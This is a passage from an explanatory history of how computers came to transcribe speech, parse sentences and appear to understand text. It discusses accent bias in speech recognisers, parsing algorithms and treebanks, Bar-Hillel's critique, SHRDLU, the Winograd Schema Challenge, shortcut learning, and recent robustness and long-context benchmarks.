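The two companies measured human transcription differently. Microsoft added the test recordings to a transcription firm's weekly workload without comment, to see how well professionals do in routine work. IBM commissioned three transcribers chosen for their past work, who listened to the recordings three or four times, and had a fourth person check their transcripts. Microsoft's method gives a fair standard for a commercial service, while IBM's comes closer to measuring what a person can hear.

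Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, so the systems had already learned their voices. On CallHome, which is the better test of how systems handle unfamiliar speech, IBM's system made about 50% more errors than its best human transcriber.

Microsoft's report gives unusually good evidence of what hardware contributed. One of its networks took 11.7 seconds to process a second of speech on a general-purpose processor and 0.15 seconds on a graphics chip. The team cut training from months to between one and three weeks by spreading it over many such chips, which they considered essential to the work. The basic network designs had existed for a long time.

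That speed let them use more recordings and larger models of English. With a single network, going from 300 to 2,000 hours of speech cut the error rate from 7.7 to 6.6 per cent on Switchboard and from 17.0 to 12.5 per cent on CallHome. Neural networks for predicting words also cut the Switchboard error rate, from 8.6 to 6.6 per cent. More searching would have helped much less, because the 500 best candidates the system found for each stretch of speech already included versions with only 2.7 per cent errors, but it did not rank them first.

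Current speech recognisers run far faster than conversation requires. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on public recordings. As of March 2026, the best average error rate on short English clips was 5.42 per cent, from a system that can transcribe an hour of audio in about seven seconds on one data-centre chip. Another system takes about half a second, with an error rate of 8.96 per cent. On longer recordings, the best average was 7.32 per cent. The recordings come from audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and speeches, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Switchboard series.

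At an error rate of 5.42 per cent, a 20-word sentence would be transcribed perfectly about a third of the time if errors were independent. In practice, errors cluster in difficult passages, so more sentences are perfect than this estimate suggests, while some contain many errors. This is good enough for many uses, such as searching recordings or drafting subtitles, but a doctor dictating a dose would still have to check the transcript.

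### Whose speech gets the errors

Speech recognition systems make far more errors with some speakers than with others. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found average error rates of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers, as *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so the cause was how the systems modelled sound rather than the speakers' choice of words.

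More recent tests still find such gaps. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives these error rates for speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States:

| System | African American | White | Chicano/a | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

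The choice of company matters as much as the speaker's background. Amazon's system made fewer errors for every group than Apple's did for white speakers. Large gaps between groups are therefore avoidable, although Amazon's error rate for Chicano and Chicana speakers was still nearly twice its rate for white speakers.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether the gaps between accents close as developers train larger systems on more data. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent on which the systems made the most errors on average. The difference in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against standard southern British, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English. The gap shrank reliably over the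 period in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

Picking the worst accent in each set makes the gaps look large, and the 16 systems are not successive versions of one product. The biggest setback, 65 points on one accent, came between a version of OpenAI's Whisper and a Meta system designed to cover over 1,000 languages. But the result is still evidence against the idea that scale alone will fix the problem. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech, 340 times as much as Microsoft used in 2016. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Of 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports, only 12 explicitly addressed accents, so a developer could easily release a system without noticing that it had got worse for some speakers.

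The same pattern appears outside English. In the tests for *Vimarsha* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, Google's Gemini Pro got 22 per cent of words wrong in read speech and nearly 39 per cent in conversation. Its error rate was over five points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates. The error rate of the most accurate system, labelled I-Conf, varied by less than two points with age, gender and area type, but by district it ranged from under 5 per cent in Bharuch, Gujarat, to 55 per cent in Koppal, Karnataka. People in those districts speak different languages, so accent explains only part of the gap.

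Contrary to expectation, programs that transcribe individual speech sounds made about as many errors on men's speech as on women's in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026). They did make more errors on Latino and Asian accents than on regional American ones.

Faster hardware made recognition immediate and let developers train on thousands of times more speech than the builders of Sphinx could. It has done much less for people whose speech is scarce in the recordings. A recogniser that already transcribes speech 500 times faster than it is spoken won't transcribe a Vietnamese accent more accurately on a faster chip. Its developers would have to collect recordings of that accent and test on them.

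### Nearly two billion ways to bracket a sentence

Even if a speech recogniser gets every word right and in order, a parser still has to determine which words belong together. In "She saw the man with the telescope", the man may have the telescope or she may have looked through it.

If each grouping joins exactly two neighbouring parts, three words allow two structures, since the middle word can join its left or right neighbour first. Four words allow 5 structures, five words allow 14, and *n* words allow (2*n* − 2)! / (*n*! × (*n* − 1)!), where *n*! means the product of all whole numbers up to *n*. A 20-word sentence therefore has 1,767,263,190 possible structures. A grammar rules out most of these, but Church and Patil (1982) noted in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* that some quite natural English sentences still have hundreds or perhaps thousands of legal structures. The main cause is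 strings of phrases such as "in the box on the table in the kitchen".

A program doesn't have to build these structures one at a time. The CKY algorithm, which John Cocke, Tadao Kasami and Daniel Younger developed separately in the 1960s, stores the analysis of each stretch of words in a table, or chart:

1. The programmer writes the grammar so that every rule joins two parts, for example an article and a noun into a noun phrase.
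2. The program makes one cell for every unbroken stretch of words. A 20-word sentence has 210.
3. It fills the one-word cells with each word's possible categories. "Flies" can be a noun or a verb.
4. It moves on to stretches of two words, then three, and so on. For each stretch it tries every place to cut it in two, looks up what it has already found for the two halves, and records any category that a rule can make from them.
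5. If the cell for the whole sentence ends up containing "sentence", the program traces its records back to recover the structures.

The saving comes from analysing "the man with the telescope" once and reusing the result in every larger structure. A 20-word sentence requires 1,330 cuts and a 40-word sentence requires 10,660, about eight times as many. This is the same cubic growth as in the earlier table of speedups. If there are 1,000 grammar rules to try at each cut and each attempt takes ten instructions, a 1-MIPS computer would finish the 20-word sentence in about 13 seconds.

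In the early 1960s, before the algorithm was widely known, Susumu Kuno and Anthony Oettinger at Harvard wrote a program that found multiple parses of a sentence. It read the sentence from left to right, keeping a list of the grammatical parts that should come next, such as a subject and then a verb. When a word could fill a part in several ways, the program followed each possibility. It ran on IBM computers slower than 1 MIPS.

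Their best-known example is "Time flies like an arrow". To an English speaker it means that time passes quickly. But it could also be an order to time some flies the way one would time an arrow, or to time only those flies that resemble an arrow, or a statement that insects called "time flies" are fond of an arrow. The Harvard program found several structures for the sentence but could not determine which one a speaker would mean. A computer a million times faster would have found them sooner, but it would not have helped the program choose among them.

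### Learning to choose a parse

Researchers needed a record of which structures people intend. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes one, the Penn Treebank, which annotators at the University of Pennsylvania made by correcting an automatic parser's output by hand. Its most used part has about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. A program can count how often each grammar rule occurs there, turn the counts into probabilities, and keep only the most probable analysis of each category in each cell of the chart. The Viterbi algorithm discards less probable alternatives in the same way for speech.

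Counting rules alone doesn't work very well, partly because the right choice often depends on particular words. In "ate spaghetti with a fork", "with a fork" usually goes with "ate", but in "ate spaghetti with sauce", "with sauce" goes with "spaghetti". David Magerman in 1995, Michael Collins in 1997 and Eugene Charniak in 2000 built parsers that made increasing use of words and context. Klein and Manning showed in *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing* (2003) that a parser could do better than Magerman's without such word statistics if it used finer grammatical categories, for example by distinguishing noun phrases used as subjects from those used as objects. In 2018 Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein had a neural network score every stretch of words, then used a version of the CKY algorithm to assemble the highest-scoring tree. Their parser improved further when they started from a network already trained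 on ordinary text without parse trees, and in 2019, with Steven Cao, they used Google's BERT for this.

The usual score combines the share of a parser's labelled phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds. Rounded, the results on the *Wall Street Journal* test set are:

| Parser | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule counts alone | 73% |
| Magerman, 1995 | 84% |
| Collins, 1997 | 88% |
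| Charniak, 2000 | 90% |
| Kitaev and Klein, 2018, treebank only | 94% |
| Kitaev and Klein, 2018, with a network pre-trained on text | 95% |
| Kitaev, Cao and Klein, 2019, with BERT | 96% |

A score of 96 per cent counts individual phrases, so many whole sentences can still contain errors. If errors are independent, only a little over half of 15-phrase sentences come out entirely right.

Scores also fall on text that doesn't read like a newspaper. Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, trained parsers on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on other kinds of text. The Berkeley parser, an older statistical program, fell from about 90 per cent on newspaper text to about 77 on web text such as emails and reviews. A neural parser without pre-training fell from 93 to 82. Pre-training with BERT raised the web score to the high 80s,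 but the parser still made more than twice as many errors on web text as on newspaper text.

### Language models as parsers

Large language models can write English that is almost always grammatical without producing a parse tree. Researchers have tested in two ways whether the models can also parse.

One way to test whether a language model can parse is to ask it for a sentence's syntactic tree. In *Constituency Parsing using LLMs*, Bai and colleagues (2023) had models including GPT-4 write out sentence structures in brackets. Given only instructions or a few examples, the models did clearly worse than specialised parsers, though open models came close after further training on the treebank. Part of the gap may arise because a model also has to follow the treebank's own conventions. In *Large Linguistic Models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons step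 by step before it answers, was far better than earlier models at drawing syntactic trees for difficult sentences.

The other way is to check whether a model prefers grammatical sentences. For BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark, Warstadt and colleagues generated 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and counted how often a model gave the correct one a higher probability. GPT-2, a small model by current standards, chose correctly in about 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 89 per cent for individual people. It had most difficulty with rules about which parts of a sentence a question can ask about, such as the one broken by "What did you leave because she said?"

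Tests of whether language models know grammar can give opposite results depending on the method. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three models directly whether sentences with difficult constructions were grammatical, and the models tended to answer yes whatever the sentence. Hu and colleagues (2024) took the same 80 sentences and compared the probabilities that models assigned to good and bad versions. By this measure, the models were highly accurate and matched finer differences in people's judgements. The second method is a fairer test of what a model has learned about grammar, but someone who wants a sentence checked or diagrammed depends on the model's actual answer.

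Faster hardware made little difference to parsing until pre-training. Parsers' scores had risen from 73 to 90 per cent using a million words of newspaper text, which a 1990s workstation could handle, and most of that gain came from the annotators' work and better statistics. Google trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words, over 3,000 times the size of the treebank's newspaper section, and training the larger version took four days on 64 of the company's specialised chips. Pre-training removed roughly a third of the neural parser's remaining errors on both newspaper and web text.

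## Do machines now comprehend what they read?

A correct parse of "The box was in the pen" identifies "the box" as the subject and "in the pen" as its location, but it doesn't show whether the pen is a writing pen or a playpen. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, used this sentence to argue that no computer would translate as well as a person.

### Why context was not enough

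Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, put the sentence "The box was in the pen" into a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it in the pen, and is happy. English speakers immediately take "pen" to mean a playpen. French has different words for a playpen and a writing pen, so a translator has to choose between them, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the choice.

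Many researchers at the time believed that a program could settle the meaning of any ambiguous word from enough of the words around it. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested this in a 1949 memorandum that started much of the work on machine translation. Bar-Hillel answered that the surrounding words are enough only for readers who already know something about the world. Readers of the story have to know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, because that isn't in the text. A list of associated words wouldn't help either, since a program that picks the writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby will misread "The inkstand was in the pen," even though it gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right.

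Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing facts. He thought this hopeless, because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the facts people know are endless. Anyone who knows a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do so.

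Bar-Hillel also warned against judging machine translation by partial success. A program might cut the possible English versions of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80, but he expected the remaining work to take many times the effort. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that he and a growing minority were now quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified translator's work, despite the progress in hardware, programming and linguistics.

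In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to advise the government agencies that paid for this research. According to Nelson (1967), ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". By then only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research on language and computers had been about full-scale translation, so the whole field lost its main source of support.

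Bar-Hillel was right that interpreting the sentence requires knowledge about boxes and pens, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write that knowledge down. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the longer paper that includes his demonstration, criticises the "overestimation of statistics" in one section, yet statistics drawn from enormous amounts of text later supplied much of what he thought unobtainable. His sentence no longer works as a test because textbooks have repeated it so often that a current language model has almost certainly been trained on the answer.

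### A complete understanding of toy blocks

Some researchers responded by limiting their programs to a small subject. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then a graduate student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids and moved them with a simulated arm. Winograd (1974) explained in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that translating a newspaper would require all the knowledge that a person brings to it. He chose a tiny subject so that he could give the program everything it needed to know.

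SHRDLU combined a parser, a dictionary whose definitions were small programs, and a database of facts such as which block supports which. These parts worked on a sentence together. The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid on the block goes into the box, or that the pyramid goes onto the block in the box. The parser first grouped "the blue pyramid on the block" as one object. The program looked for such an object in the scene, found none, and had the parser try another grouping. The Harvard parser of the early 1960s could list several structures for "Time flies like an arrow" but had no scene to check them against.

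The program could also learn words. Winograd told it that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and it then built one on request. It kept a record of its goals, so a user could ask why it had moved a block and keep asking why until it replied that the user had told it to. The program ran on a computer slower than 1 MIPS.

In a 1985 book, the philosopher John Haugeland imagined somebody offering SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block. *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026) retells the exchange. SHRDLU has no definition of "trade". The user explains that a trade is a free exchange of property, but then SHRDLU needs definitions of "free", then "act", then "people". A child might reply to the same offer that he already has a squirt gun, and a second one is worth less to him. Haugeland argued that the facts that might matter to a trade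 have no natural boundary, so nobody can build a miniature world that contains trading and little else.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked with Winograd at MIT, were more hopeful. They believed that a computer with enough memory and processing power could understand many such small worlds, according to *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017), a profile in the management magazine strategy+business. Winograd's lectures contain a reason to doubt this. He said that in programs that reasoned by general logic, doubling the number of facts squared the running time, and that most such programs held fewer than a hundred facts. Suppose that 100 facts take a million steps, or one second at 1 MIPS. Then 200 facts take a trillion steps, or more than eleven days, and cutting that back to one second would take 40 years of Moore's Law. SHRDLU avoided this problem because its procedures specified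 what to try next, but a person had to write every procedure.

According to the profile in strategy+business, Winograd's later project, a language for representing knowledge, failed partly because computers were too weak for it. He has since called the criticism of SHRDLU's narrowness perfectly legitimate.

He had described the gap himself in 1974. In the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke", "it" could mean the bottle or the table. If the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, "it" is the table, which needs repair. If the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, "it" is the bottle, and the spilled Coke has marked the table. A listener works this out from what people want and why they mention things, and SHRDLU could do very little of that.

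The Universe of Discourse describes a February 2026 chat in which its writer asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to act as if it had a blocks world, then made it Haugeland's offer. Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirt gun but could simply add a red block to the table. When the writer proposed to designate the squirt gun as Claude's property, Claude agreed to the trade and joked about threatening uncooperative pyramids. One informal chat based on a published example is weak evidence, but Claude did give the kind of sensible reply that Haugeland had asked for.

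### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test for the kind of knowledge that SHRDLU lacked. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after a pair of sentences in Winograd's thesis. The best-known example is about packing:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

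The question is what "it" refers to. In the sentence with "large" it is the trophy, because a large object is hard to fit into something. In the sentence with "small" it is the suitcase, because a small container holds less. Readers usually don't notice that the pronoun is ambiguous.

The pairing was meant to defeat guesswork. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right about one sentence and wrong about its twin, so it will score 50 per cent on average if the examiners use one sentence from each pair at random. So will a program that relies on any other clue that is identical in both sentences. A word-association program would likewise get one of Bar-Hillel's two sentences about the inkstand wrong.

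The word that differs between the two sentences in a pair could still give the answer away, so the designers had rules against that too. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of rejected pairs. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" (or "carcinogenic") fails because pills can't be pregnant. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" (or "slow") fails because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. These rules made good pairs hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences.

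Scores stayed near chance for years and then rose very quickly:

| Date | Best result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in the only official contest, on 60 related pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | First system above chance on the original collection | 57% |
| May 2019 | Language model with extra training | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, Facebook's language model, with extra training | 90.1% |
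| For comparison | People | about 95% |

The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Most of the 2016 entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which didn't help with new ones. RoBERTa had learned from a very large amount of ordinary text, and researchers then trained it further on about 44,000 similar problems written by paid online contributors.

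Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's developers, concluded that it had been easy for people and easy to mark but had not adequately measured common sense. Some of the sentences broke the designers' own rules. Other researchers found that a program could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the most widely used version from simple word patterns. For example, if a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, a program can pick the roof because people often mention roofs and repairs together. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues corrected for such clues, for lenient marking and for knowledge picked up from the training text, and the models' scores fell considerably.

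The test is also narrow, covering only pronouns that refer to something already named. It leaves out sentences such as "I went to the hospital but they sent me home". A model trained to resolve pronouns might use the fact that large things don't fit into small containers to answer these questions but fail to use it for any other kind. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever engineering without producing any understanding of language.

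Part of this criticism applies only to specially trained systems. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, the source of those 44,000 problems. Gevers and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande's test sentences for *WinoWhat*. Every model they tried did worse on the new wording, although having the original sentences in the training data hadn't raised scores much. They used open models that were already much less capable than the best available, so the result mainly shows that one fixed wording can overstate an ability.

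### Guessing from shared words

In shortcut learning, a network picks up a clue that works on its training examples but isn't what the task is about. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) demonstrated this for language in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

They studied a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. The usual training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that networks answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first, and wrote down three versions of this shortcut, with cases where each one fails:

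| Shortcut: say yes if the second sentence | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| is an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| is a complete grammatical part of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

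Among the MNLI training pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, 2,158 have the answer "yes" and 261 do not. A network that always answers "yes" to such pairs therefore makes few mistakes on them in training.

To detect this reliance on shortcuts, the researchers generated 30,000 new pairs from templates and named the collection HANS. The shortcuts give the right answer for only half of these pairs. The researchers then tested four networks trained on MNLI, including Google's BERT, which was right about 84 per cent of the time on ordinary pairs. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when the shortcut was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, far less than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

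McCoy and colleagues then added pairs like those in HANS to the training data, and the networks stopped making most of these errors. So the networks could learn the distinction between paying and being paid, but MNLI contained few examples that required it. In a follow-up, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random choices made in training. They found that similar scores on ordinary pairs hid large differences between the networks. The ordinary scores all fell between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, while scores on HANS pairs that swap the subject and the object ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

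Later models depend less on this shortcut. Si and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples in its prompt instead of training it on MNLI, and it scored roughly 75 per cent on HANS and 78 per cent on ordinary pairs. The gap had almost closed, though GPT-3 still got about a quarter of its answers wrong. HANS has been public since 2019, so a high score from a newer model would be weaker evidence than it once was.

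Newer models have other shortcuts. In 2025 Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that language models associate grammatical patterns with topics. Because many geography questions have the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?", a model may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has that pattern but no meaning. The team found signs of this in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick as well as in smaller models.

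### Can text alone supply meaning?

Some critics think that better tests would miss the point, because a system that learns only from text can't learn what words mean. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case for this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Their argument runs as follows:

1. The form of language is what one can observe of it, such as marks on a page or sounds.
2. Meaning is the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to convey by it, and people mostly intend to convey something about the world outside language.
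3. To understand an utterance is to recover that intention from its form.
4. A language model learns from form alone.
5. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out how it relates to anything outside itself.
6. A system trained only on form therefore can't learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it has no idea what to suggest.

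Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it replied with nonsense. Larger models soon produced sensible advice about bears, which shows that a system can do much more with form than the octopus story suggests. This doesn't refute the argument, because those models have read a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus has only two people's messages.

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the second premise. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. People talk sensibly about electrons, justice and unicorns, though they can't point to any of them. If meaning consists largely of relations between concepts, text contains plenty of evidence about it. Defenders of Bender and Koller can answer that people connect at least some words directly to things they see and do, and that the rest depend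 on those.

The fifth premise can be tested by experiment. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. A small second network could then identify what was on each square from the first network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered that activity to flip a piece, the first network's moves changed to fit the new position. The first network had recovered facts about the board from sequences of symbols.

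Networks can also do well without recovering the whole structure. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained one on taxi routes through New York, and it gave correct directions nearly every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. Whether form is enough seems to depend on how closely it depends on what it describes. Every legal move in Othello depends on the state of the board, but a network can memorise many taxi routes without a correct map.

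Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what text leaves out by asking people and language models to rate about 4,400 words on properties such as how pleasant the thing is, how it looks or smells, and which parts of the body people use with it. Models agreed closely with people on emotional and abstract properties, less closely on sensory ones, and least on those involving movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual properties. This supports a weaker version of the fifth premise, in which text conveys some aspects of meaning better than others instead of conveying none.

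The fourth premise no longer describes most leading models, which also learn from images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained on form alone, so these models fall partly outside it.

Researchers can measure whether a machine's answers stay right when the same facts are reworded, reordered or mixed with irrelevant details. The scores can't settle what meaning is, but they address the narrower concern of someone who needs a contract summarised.

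### Do the answers survive a change of wording?

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took school mathematics problems that models could solve and added a clause to each that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, a man picks kiwis over three days. The researchers added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five. Such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent across the models tested, which are now at least two generations old.

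Models that reason step by step before answering are harder to distract, but in 2025 Rajeev and colleagues distracted one, DeepSeek R1, by adding irrelevant sentences to problems, such as the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Well-chosen sentences roughly tripled the number of wrong answers, though most answers stayed correct because R1 made few errors to begin with. The researchers had searched for sentences that would cause errors, so the result shows more about how R1 performs with a hostile user than with an ordinary one.

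The way instructions are delivered can affect a model's performance more than irrelevant detail does. Laban and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or a database query and split them into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns of a conversation. The 15 models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed on average 39 per cent worse than with the complete instructions. They did nearly as well as with the original when given all the pieces in a single message, so splitting and rewording the text did not cause most of the drop. The models tended to settle on an answer before they had all the facts and then stick to it.

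Comparisons with people have had mixed results. Dentella and colleagues (2024) asked seven models and 400 people short questions, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy if "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". As a group, the models did about as well as chance and often changed their answers when asked again, while people did clearly better. The result applies to older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

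SimpleBench, a set of trick questions from 2024, allows a comparison over time. One question includes a lot of arithmetic about how many ice cubes someone drops into a hot frying pan each minute, and the task is to say how many whole cubes are left at the end. The answer is none, because they melt. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 per cent on the test.

| Model | Date | SimpleBench score |
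|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | autumn 2024 | 41.7% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | mid-2025 | 62.4% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Nine people | 2024 | 83.7% |

Nine people are too few for a precise baseline, and the questions are meant to mislead. Their wording suggests a calculation, but finding the answer requires knowledge of the world. Even so, the models closed most of the gap in little more than a year.

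### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can define a concept correctly can usually apply it, so an examiner doesn't have to test every possible use. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference may fail for language models, because exams designed for people catch the mistakes people make, and a model may make different ones. When a model passes such an exam without understanding the concept, they call it "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Prince Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

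In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in the missing word of a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. It was then asked whether the word rhymed, and correctly said that it didn't.

They repeated this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, their error rate was 0.55 when recognising examples and 0.40 when producing or editing them, on a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means guessing.

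This is good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models is a weaker sign of understanding than one from a student. The evidence would be stronger with a human comparison group, because people also misapply concepts they can define. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and of the three named here, only R1 was built to reason at length before answering. Rhyme is also an awkward test for systems that learn mainly from spelling.

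### Conversation, long documents and translation

People have long been fooled when judging understanding by conversation. Winograd described how ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist. Whenever a user typed "I am" followed by anything, the program displayed a question about how long the user had been that way. Any mention of a mother produced a request to hear more about the family, even in the sentence "The prince's mother is the queen". Winograd warned that users read their own ideas of understanding into such replies.

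Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, included ELIZA in a Turing test in 2025. In each round, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then decided which was the person. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine in half of the rounds.

| System | Share of rounds in which judges took it for the person |
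|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play the same kind of person | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without that instruction | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without that instruction | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knows internet slang, judges took it for a human more often than they did the actual people. This was the first well-controlled result of its kind, and it would have surprised most researchers ten years earlier. But GPT-4.5 succeeded only half as often without that instruction, which can't have doubled its comprehension. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can answer questions about a text and ELIZA can't. Judges mostly made small talk, so the test measured how human a system seemed in casual conversation.

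Long documents are harder to comprehend. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) hid one sentence in a text and asked models a question that shared hardly any words with that sentence. The sentence might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a reader has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, much as Bar-Hillel's reader has to know the size of a playpen. GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7 per cent in texts of 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. Most of the other models lost more than half of their accuracy at that length.

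Newer models can search much longer texts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent on a test with a million tokens of text, compared with 18.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months earlier. The text is a conversation with eight very similar requests hidden in it, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one. This mostly requires finding and counting, so a high score shows that a model can locate a passage but is weaker evidence that it can connect facts from different chapters.

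Translation has changed most since ALPAC. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, professional annotators judged translations of whole documents in about 15 language pairs. The organisers had deliberately made the test difficult, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for most pairs. But the ranking is based on average quality, so it can't show that sentences like Bar-Hillel's no longer cause errors. He held that a translation service would need a human editor as long as such sentences occurred sometimes, even if a whole article might not contain one. Someone who can't read the original won't notice when one is mistranslated.

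## How did computers come to recognise objects?

The word "cup" has the same three letters wherever it appears in a text file, but a cup in a photograph has no fixed code. A camera produces a grid of numbers for the brightness of each dot. The cup's numbers are lower in dimmer light, and they appear elsewhere in the grid if the cup moves. Turning the cup may hide its handle, and if a plate is in front of it, the plate's numbers replace some of the cup's. Two photos of the same cup can easily differ more, dot by dot, than photos of a cup and a bowl in the same light.

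To find a particular cup in a photo, a program could compare the photo with small stored pictures of the cup in, say, 10,000 positions, 10 sizes, 1,000 viewing angles and 10 kinds of lighting. Covering every combination would take a billion comparisons, and at 400 steps each a 1-MIPS computer would need more than four and a half days. A current chip could finish in seconds, but the program would find only that cup, and only with nothing in front of it. A mug of another shape would need its own set of pictures.

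### Blocks, and a summer in 1966

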